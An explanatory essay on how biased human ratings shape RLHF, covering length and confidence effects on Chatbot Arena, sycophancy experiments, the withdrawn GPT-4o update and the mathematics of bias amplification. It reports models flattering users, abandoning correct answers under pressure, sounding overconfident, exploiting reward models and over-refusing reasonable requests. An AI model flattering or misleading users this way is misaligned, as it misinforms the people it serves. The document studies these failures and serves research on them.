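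To test that, participants would have to compare the same pairs again later, which Wu leaves for future work. The one indirect hint in the data is that participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many of these comparisons must have been close, or the participants had different standards from the original raters. Earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes found that accepting a swapped choice can change what people choose later. Asking raters to justify a wrongly recorded choice could therefore fail to catch the error and also change their later choices.

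### RLHF as a survey

If people form many of their preferences while answering, collecting them is more like running an opinion poll than reading a thermometer. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) proposes that RLHF is partly survey research. Pollsters have to decide whom to ask, what the questions mean and how to combine the answers, and survey researchers have standards for each. The paper finds that current RLHF falls short of several of these standards, including those for whether a question measures what it is supposed to and whose views the raters represent.

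Someone designing a good survey for a booking assistant would first define the population, such as everyone who might phone the restaurant, and then check that "Which reply is better?" means roughly the same thing to all of them. A company that hires 40 contractors and asks them which reply is better skips both steps. Repeating the question would show whether the answers are stable, but not whether the contractors resemble the callers.

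RLHF also differs from an opinion poll because companies tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, which pollsters try hard to avoid. D'Alonzo and colleagues compare this side of RLHF to content moderation, in which workers apply a company's rules about what to allow. Someone who likes blunt answers should say so in a survey, but as a moderator should follow the rules even if the rules favour tact. When a company collects both kinds of judgement under the name "human preferences", outsiders can't easily tell whether a chatbot's manner came from the raters' own preferences or from their instructions.

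Raters may also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. Answers meant to improve a chatbot differ from reports of personal taste, though they are not necessarily less useful.

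### Training people to choose differently

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this influence as something developers can use. An RLHF program has to assume a rule by which people turn their goals into choices. If people use a different rule, the program learns the wrong goals. Researchers usually look for a more accurate rule, but this team tried to get people to follow the one the program already assumes.

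The experiments used a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. A van loses a point for each ordinary move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring and then chose between two short routes. They could follow one rule and prefer the route that has earned more points so far, or follow another and prefer the route with better decisions, given what the van can still earn. A van that turns back for a coin may win under the first rule, while one that heads for the destination wins under the second.

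The team tried showing people the relevant figures, training them to use a rule, and changing only the question. Each time, a control group chose without that help. The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule.

| Method | Rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Better decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
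| | Better decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Changing the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Better decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the figures had a large effect, but developers could not normally do this because the figures depend on the goals that the program is meant to learn. Training people is more practical, and for the points rule its effect carried over to a second game with different scoring, where matching choices rose from 60.0% to 86.3%. The effect did not carry over for the decisions rule, perhaps because that rule was harder to calculate and people got tired.

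Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the points rule by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference, possibly because people were already thinking that way. The training and question experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded many participants for not understanding the game or failing an attention check, including 33 of 60 in the question experiment. The results therefore apply to people who understood the task well, and a company's average rater might respond less.

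### Whether training removes a bias

The researchers say their methods change how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring. Someone who wants the van to earn as much as possible but picks a route because it looks tidy has made a mistake, which training can correct.

Untrained people's choices matched the points rule only about half the time, and matched the decisions rule much more often. After training, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for the points rule and 6.3 for the decisions rule, yet both groups followed their rule about equally often. Trained participants also answered a different question from untrained ones. The points group said which path had "the highest score so far" instead of which they preferred,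 so their answers may show that they could follow an instruction they only half agreed with.

For chatbots, there is usually no scoring table to show whether training has corrected raters or given them a new bias. Suppose a company trains raters to prefer concise restaurant-booking assistants. The training removes an error if raters had been choosing chatty replies only because those came first on the screen, but it replaces their taste with the company's if they like some conversation. Their choices would become more consistent in both cases, so the company could not find out which had happened by repeating the comparisons.

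The answer depends partly on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they may extend the developers' own judgement, supply evidence about what is true or good, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave. If a company wants raters to apply its policy, teaching them the policy is part of the job, and departures from it are errors. If it wants evidence, training helps only when it makes the ratings more accurate, which the company has to check against something other than the ratings. If raters are supposed to speak for the public, teaching them which answer to prefer defeats the purpose.

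Some training is fairly safe in all of these cases. A company can teach raters to read both answers in full, explain how the scale works and let them declare a tie, without telling them what to like. If it teaches a preference, it could keep an untrained group and publish both sets of results, so that others can see how much of the preference came from the training. It could also ask the trained raters how far they agree with the rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did with one question at the end of their study. Without that question, the two trained groups would have looked almost the same.

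## Length, confidence and agreement as influences on raters

A rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks better researched, even if some of its details are wrong. Suppose someone asks a booking assistant whether a restaurant has step-free access. One version answers "Yes." Another writes three paragraphs about a ramp, a lift and an accessible toilet. The rater can see which answer is longer, but would have to phone the restaurant to check either one.

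Raters who treat length and confidence as signs of knowledge are using a mental shortcut like those Tversky and Kahneman described. It works fairly well for judging people, since someone who knows a subject can usually say more about it and sound surer. It works less well for judging language models, which can write several confident paragraphs about something that doesn't exist.

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. Elangovan and colleagues warn that it favours fluent answers, because people tend to believe statements that are easy to understand. Of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, nine relied on people's impressions, given on rating scales, to judge whether a model's answers were factually correct and complete.

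Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) describe an apparent halo effect in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. To check that their crowdworkers were paying attention, they included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. An answer to the wrong question is no more likely to contain false statements, and the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

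Raters can also give too much weight to faults that are easy to spot. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

Much of the evidence on length comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website run by the research group LMSYS and later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site ranks the chatbots from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength score and predicts the result of each contest from the difference between the two scores.

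Some Chatbot Arena rankings looked odd in 2024. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was reputed to be much more capable. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, examined contests between the two and reported that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Refusing a reasonable request is a fault, but it is less clear that line breaks make an answer better.

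In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS tried to separate style from content by adding style to the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (style difference)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, so zero means A is equally likely to win or lose. LMSYS included four style features, each with its own weight: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. An extra 20 tokens (the word fragments models process) therefore matters little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

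The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together from all the votes. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than usual for them, the regression attributes those extra wins to length. Whatever style does not explain counts as the model's strength.

For example, suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers have 300 tokens to B's 100. The length difference is (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. LMSYS also rescales the features to make their weights comparable, so suppose this turns 0.5 into 2. The published weight for length is 0.249, so length adds 0.249 × 2 ≈ 0.50 to A's log-odds. A's actual log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, so the difference in strength is 0.41 − 0.50 = −0.09. A would therefore win only about 48% of contests between equally long answers, which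 puts it below B in the style-controlled ranking even though it is above B in the ordinary one.

Of the style features, length had by far the largest weight. In an otherwise even contest, one rescaled unit of extra length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of extra lists raises it to less than 51%. Controlling for style changed some models' ranks considerably. Several models can share a rank in this selection from the overall ranking.

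| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini fell further when LMSYS controlled only for formatting than when it controlled only for length, although length has the larger weight. Long answers tend to contain more lists and headings, so controlling for one feature partly controls for the other. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. The combined correction is therefore more reliable than any estimate of the separate effects of length and formatting.

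### When a longer answer is better

The main objection to style control is that extra length can make an answer better. An answer that adds that the restaurant's lift is out of order until Friday is longer than "Yes" and much more useful to someone in a wheelchair. If a model's longer answers are usually its better ones, the regression attributes some of their quality to length, and a model that writes more because it includes more useful information ranks too low. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and more accurate.

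Formatting raises a similar difficulty, since a list of opening hours is easier to read than a paragraph of them. But one-off votes may exaggerate how much formatting matters to users. Elangovan and colleagues cite research showing that a product's looks influence people most at first, and that usability matters more as they keep using it. They also describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level menu even though they worked faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu.

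The style-controlled ranking estimates which model people would choose if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted, but it does not show whether they were wrong to prefer longer ones. To find out, researchers would need to randomise length while holding content fixed, for instance by showing some voters a full answer and others a shorter version with the same facts. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

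Style control has since become a regular part of such rankings. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes its use in the public ranking run by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. But the style weights do not carry over to every task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and returned to the formula without style control for that ranking. Arena had also begun turning some ordinary chats into contests, and found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 it added a term to the regression for each of these biases, as it had for style.

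Arena has also begun to rank models partly on what users do. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files or ask the model to try again. These signals reflect usefulness better than a vote on appearance does, though users may also download a well-presented file that contains a mistake.

### Cheerful answers

Arena voters also seem to like enthusiasm. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), LMArena used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Much of this advantage probably came from other differences between the answers, because in a regression that included length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Emojis had almost no effect.

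Tone is also hard to separate from accuracy. LMArena's example of a negative answer is a condescending reply that gives the wrong answer (seven instead of one) to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has. Its example of a very negative answer correctly dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, perhaps because a blunt answer is often the right response to a silly question.

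A developer can exploit these preferences to rank higher. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and added Meta's public version. The experimental version was among the models that dropped when LMArena controlled for tone as well as formatting. Arena's *Product Changelog* reports that since July 2026 the site has also ranked models using reward models trained on past votes, so voters' tastes can now affect rankings without any new votes.

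### Confident tone

A program can count words and headings, but it is harder to tell whether a confident tone has misled a rater. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding hidden instructions about tone and wording to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One instruction was to answer authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Two others were to use complex language and to use words suitable for a child.

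The team collected 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Because the hidden instructions might also change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer answers that misrepresented information in the request. They missed more of these errors when the answer was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the model had to sound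 uncertain.

Complex language did not have the same effect. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex answers, but the crowdworkers' estimates hardly changed. It therefore seems unlikely that the crowdworkers were simply impressed by any text that sounded expert.

The researchers' checks are the weakest part of this comparison. The researchers designed the experiment and could presumably notice the difference in tone, and they accept that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Independent fact-checkers who did not know the hypothesis would have been better. Still, the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers while the crowdworkers found more, and only a rather specific bias in the researchers would explain that.

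Assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that raters gave higher scores because the answers sounded confident. Good answers may sound more assertive, or raters may describe an answer as assertive because they like it.

### Errors that overall scores hide

An overall score can also fail to reflect mistakes that raters would have noticed if asked to look for them. In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers check 900 answers for ten kinds of error, while a different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score.

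Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about them. Harmful content was one of these, and raters would presumably mark it down if they saw more of it.

The estimated effect of factual errors may be small because the people giving overall scores did not check the facts, or because they noticed the mistakes but cared more about something else. Crowdworkers also agreed less when labeling factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when labeling refusals (0.94). Unreliable labels usually make an effect look smaller in a regression, so factual errors may have mattered more to the raters than the estimate suggests.

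Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and checking each one. For the restaurant, a rater would check separately whether it has a ramp, a lift and an accessible toilet. Neat paragraphs and a confident tone would then have less influence, because the rater would not have to judge the whole answer at once. Checking takes longer, but a developer could do it for a sample of answers and see how often the overall scores favoured the less accurate answer.

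### Plain statements and newer models

Hosking and colleagues used older models, including Llama 2. Later research suggests that a model can mislead people without sounding especially authoritative. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. "The restaurant has a lift" may therefore be more persuasive than "I'm absolutely certain the restaurant has a lift". Removing emphatic phrases will not solve the problem unless the model also expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

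Language models tend to overestimate how often they are right. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. Every model in the comparison was more confident than the people, and models about as accurate as the people overestimated themselves far more. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites research finding that training on human preferences makes this overconfidence worse.

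These results help explain why raters overrate confident wrong answers. If people's confidence is usually close to their accuracy, it is reasonable to trust a confident stranger. But when raters extend that trust to a model that sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers, they give the wrong ones too much credit. Newer models may estimate their own accuracy better, but raters would still need evidence of that before relying on tone.

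### Agreement with the user

An answer's length and confidence don't depend on who reads it, but it can only agree with someone who has expressed a view. Raters may therefore react differently to agreement depending on whose conversation they are judging. An answer might flatter a user who is rating their own chat, but not a contractor who is comparing answers to a stranger's prompt.

Preference data suggest that raters favor answers that agree with the user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite research by Sharma and colleagues which found that such answers can win comparisons even when they are no more truthful. This may be partly because raters can more easily see whether an answer agrees with the user than whether the user is right.

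Experiments with users suggest the same. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 2,405 people in the United States. About two-thirds imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

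In all three experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average quality ratings 9% higher in both of its experiments, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. The effect on how people judged themselves was larger. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" than those who had talked to the other chatbot, and they were less willing to apologise or put things right.

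This second effect may help explain the first. Someone who leaves a chat more convinced that they were right has more reason to think the chatbot gave good advice. The chatbot has then changed the standard by which the user rates it, and this cannot be detected from a rating collected at the end of the chat.

The live chats can't show that any individual rating was mistaken, because the researchers heard only one side of each conflict and some participants may have been in the right. The imagined dilemmas at least had a consensus for comparison. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, whereas RLHF raters usually see two answers side by side and may notice flattery more easily.

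### How much agreement people like

More agreement does not always lead to a better rating. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to create four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. Of the other three, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no added personality instructions.

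The researchers measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one, and how often it accepted a user's questionable assumptions. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rate it on five-point scales. The table's last two columns show how much higher each version scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

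| Version | Right answer after pressure | Accepted assumptions | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | – | – |
| No added instructions | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People clearly liked the objective version least, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the one without added instructions. That version already agreed with users a great deal, so further agreement may have had little room to raise ratings. A developer could not have learned from such ratings that the strongly sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

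The participants discussed matters of opinion, and the researchers measured accuracy separately on factual questions, so the participants did not knowingly choose agreement over accuracy. The instructions also changed the model's manner, not only its willingness to disagree. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, people may have disliked how the objective version expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. Testing a version that disagreed as often but more warmly would help settle this.

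In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, though the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Still, a company that looked only at satisfaction could easily have mistaken a more pleasant assistant for a more useful one.

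Extreme flattery seems to put people off. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to personal and workplace conflicts, ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived quality rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell as flattery increased. In most cases, the most flattering replies did not seem warmer either. This fits the other two experiments if their sycophantic chatbots stayed below the level that people find excessive. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did, so it was probably not flattering enough to arouse suspicion.

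*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that warnings changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Raters who are warned about flattery might therefore give flattering answers lower scores, but the answers might still shift their views of who was right.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of users' approval misleading a company. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a training reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people click in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers.

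OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened generally. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

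Before release, the standard evaluations, including those of the chatbot's behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes the model more agreeable, and a test that counts those ratings then shows an improvement.

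The expert testers had a different standard. They were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles well, and those principles discourage sycophancy. Some sensed that something was off but did not identify it as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

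The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. The testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, though OpenAI does not report how often this happened. Their unease was still a good reason to look further. If the company had spent a few more days asking them what felt wrong, it might have found something it could measure.

By the Sunday after the release, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst effects, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version of the model. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Later research gives some support to that concern. *Sycophantic AI makes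 human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a negative effect on people's other relationships, which a thumbs up at the end of a chat would not capture.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It said problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process and publish each update's known limitations. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early and comment on them. If these volunteers like agreeable answers as much as the people in the A/B test did, their comments could be misleading in the same way.

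The sycophancy tests are probably the most useful of these changes because they can work without measuring whether anyone likes the answers. Naveed and Fain used a test that describes each of 1,591 conflicts from both sides. A chatbot that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably siding with whoever is asking, although in some conflicts neither person is at fault. GPT-5.4-mini told both people they did nothing wrong in 25% of cases without special instructions and in 63% when told to be strongly sycophantic. Before releasing a new version of a chatbot, a developer can run it and the old version on the same conflicts and investigate if the percentage rises sharply, even if users in the A/B test are very happy with the new version.

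## How training absorbs biased judgements and how it can correct for them

Even if only 53% of raters prefer a flattering reply to an equally good plain one, a chatbot trained on their choices may end up flattering people nearly every time. Training first turns the small lead into a difference in reward, then makes the chatbot favour replies with higher reward.

### From choices to rewards

RLHF usually assumes that each answer has a true reward, r, and that raters' choices follow it imperfectly. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

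P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow differences in reward. If A's reward is one point higher, a rater with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks A 99% of the time.

Developers typically use the same β for every choice, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. The exact value of β matters little in theory, because halving it doubles the rewards that fit the same choices.

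The reward model starts with poor guesses for r and improves them by reducing a loss, which for each comparison is:

loss = −log logistic(β(r_chosen − r_rejected))

With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 if both answers have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer is two points ahead and 2.13 if it is two points behind. When many raters compare the same pair, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability of each answer being chosen equals the share of raters who chose it.

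Now suppose raters are also drawn to something other than quality, such as flattery. A bias term, b, represents this extra pull towards A:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B + b))

If the answers are equally good, r_A − r_B is zero, and raters with a bias b towards A choose it with probability logistic(βb). The loss has no term for b, so the reward model can fit this preference only by giving A a reward b points higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work this out for a bias that raises the share of raters choosing A from 50% to 53%. With β = 1, the difference in reward is ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12.

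This calculation is exact for a single pair. A real reward model scores many pairs with the same parameters, so it only approximates the result for each. But if raters favour flattering answers by a small margin on thousands of prompts, the reward model can learn to score flattery higher in general.

### How optimisation enlarges the gap

In the last step of RLHF, a penalty of strength λ keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. In the ideal case, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(0.12/λ).

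Suppose the chatbot initially gives the flattering and plain replies equally often. If λ = 1, after training it will give the flattering one 53% of the time, as often as raters chose it. The share rises to 77% if λ = 0.1 and 92% if λ = 0.05. These values are illustrative. A weaker penalty lets the chatbot gain more from real differences in quality, but it also increases the effect of the bias.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) work out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

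Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create that gap. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement less common.

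Strong optimisation can also reverse which kind of answer training favours, because it depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in ten is excellent and scores 5, and the rest score 0. Weak optimisation favours agreeing answers because their average is higher (1 against 0.5), but strong optimisation favours the excellent corrections.

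Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, to which the user had added a wrong guess. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for three reward models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

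The researchers then tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became less sycophantic on most prompts, but more sycophantic on the third of prompts where agreeing with the user's misconception had the higher average reward.

Some of the measured gap may come from style. The model was told to support the user when writing the agreeing answers and to put accuracy first when writing the others, so the two groups probably also differed in warmth. The researchers acknowledge this but did not control for length or tone.

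They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to like answers that agree with it. This is untested, but if it is right, thumbs-up ratings from users are a riskier training signal than comparisons by contractors, which would fit what happened to GPT-4o.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. If these answers all score 0.12 too high and otherwise score the same as answers that correct the belief, the right deduction is 0.12. They prove that their penalty is the smallest change that stops agreement from rising above its starting level, but they did not test it. The penalty would not remove sycophancy that a model already had before RLHF. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including implied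 agreement, and someone who knows which beliefs are false.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

Developers rarely know how many of their labels are wrong, so Wu deliberately added errors to HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Wu randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons, then trained two kinds of reward model on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Wu tested both on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

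The experiment's two main measures were pairwise accuracy, which is how often the preferred answer gets the higher score, and the reward margin, which is how much higher that score is on average. According to a curve fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and Gemma-2-2B's halves at 32.6%. Accuracy is much less sensitive to swapped labels. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With half the labels swapped, it fell by 17.4 points and was no better than chance.

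The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this pattern. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A. Randomly swapping a fifth of the labels lowers A's share to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.75, which nearly halves the difference in reward, but A still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it stays the same.

If every difference in reward shrinks by the same proportion, the developer can therefore compensate for the smaller margin with a weaker penalty. Changes in the order of answers are more worrying. With 10% of labels swapped, the order changed in about 11% of test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these pairs would probably also have changed order if Wu had retrained the model on the original labels with a different random seed.

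The reward models also came to rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With half the labels swapped, which makes them pure noise, the ordinary correlation was only 0.15 and the rank correlation was 0.39, so length explained only part of the order. Wu's claim that a model trained on pure noise orders answers by length is therefore too strong.

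Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu again swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. For DeBERTa, the order changed in 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swap and 40% after the small-margin swap.

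Swapped labels on close pairs harm a reward model more than swapped labels on obvious pairs, even though the obvious pairs produce a very large loss when swapped. Wu suggests that this is because a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. Whatever the reason, this is a problem for developers, because people are also least consistent when two answers seem about equally good.

### The best-of-N test

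To test whether damaged reward models select worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from the first answer alone, then from two, four and so on up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers.

With intact labels, choosing from more answers raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels and disappeared at 50%, when the selection was no better than picking an answer at random. Yet the scores given by the damaged models kept rising as they chose from more answers, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of two even if all the scores are meaningless. A company that watches only its reward model's score during training could see that score rise steadily while the answers get no better.

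The test's standard of quality is flawed because the reward model that scored the selected answers was trained on ordinary human choices and shares whatever biases they contain. Best-of-N also leaves the language model unchanged, whereas full RLHF can train it to produce new kinds of answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The 16.3% and 32.6% are amounts of error added to a dataset whose original labels already contained many errors. Wu puts the existing error rate at 10–15%, citing 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters. That agreement suggests a higher rate, because if both groups made independent errors equally often, each would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy.

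Other researchers have found a similarly gradual decline. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 80.4% on a standard test after training with a quarter of its labels replaced at random, and 75.7% with half replaced. Replacing a label at random is milder than swapping it, because the random label is sometimes right.

### Why random swaps are a poor model of bias

Random swaps in raters' choices affect both answers alike, while a bias favours one of them. Suppose 60% of raters would choose a correct answer over a flattering one if nothing distorted their judgement.

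| Source of error | Choose the correct answer | Choose the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% |
| A fifth of all labels swapped at random | 56% | 44% |
| A fifth of those who would choose the correct answer choose the flattering one | 48% | 52% |

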